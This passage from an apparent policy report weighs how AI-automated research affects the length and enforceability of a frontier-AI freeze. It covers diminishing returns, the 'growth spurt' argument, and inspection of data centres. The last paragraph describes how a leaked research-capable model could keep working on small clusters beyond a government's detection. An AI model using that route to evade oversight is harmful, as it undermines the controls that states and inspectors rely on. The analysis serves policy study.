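Even if the staff's own estimate is right, AI assistance would add less than a year of progress over a five-year freeze. Small gains in usefulness matter much more close to the 15% threshold. At 15%, methods would keep improving at their old rate, and above it they would speed up, although training runs still couldn't grow.

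Cunningham and colleagues think that each new point helps more than the last. They cite a test of research decisions at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. A later freeze would leave in place AI systems that are better at research, which is another reason to expect a freeze in 2029 to cause a shorter delay than one in 2027.

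There are also reasons to expect the acceleration to fade. AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and for their experiments, and in a freeze these uses compete. AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the process. Suppose training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one of them. Total compute falls by only about half, and further work on that step saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They add that AI might get much better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other work. AI research could then speed up while AGI, which would have to do most kinds of intellectual work, remained far off.

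Automated research would also weaken a pause that applied only to human researchers. In 2026 such a pause would still have stopped most progress, because Anthropic's agents needed people to set their tasks and supervise them. If AI systems reached AL5, a company could continue its research without human researchers. The government would then have to control how companies used existing models as well as what they trained.

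Inspectors might be able to detect forbidden research while it stays in large data centres. Anthropic already checks every action its agents take on its main platform before they carry it out, and inspectors could in principle use similar records. Detection would be much harder if a model capable of research leaked. Barnett points out that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run a copy. Progress would be slower on a cluster that small because it would support far fewer AI researchers than a data centre, but a government might not be able to find every cluster.
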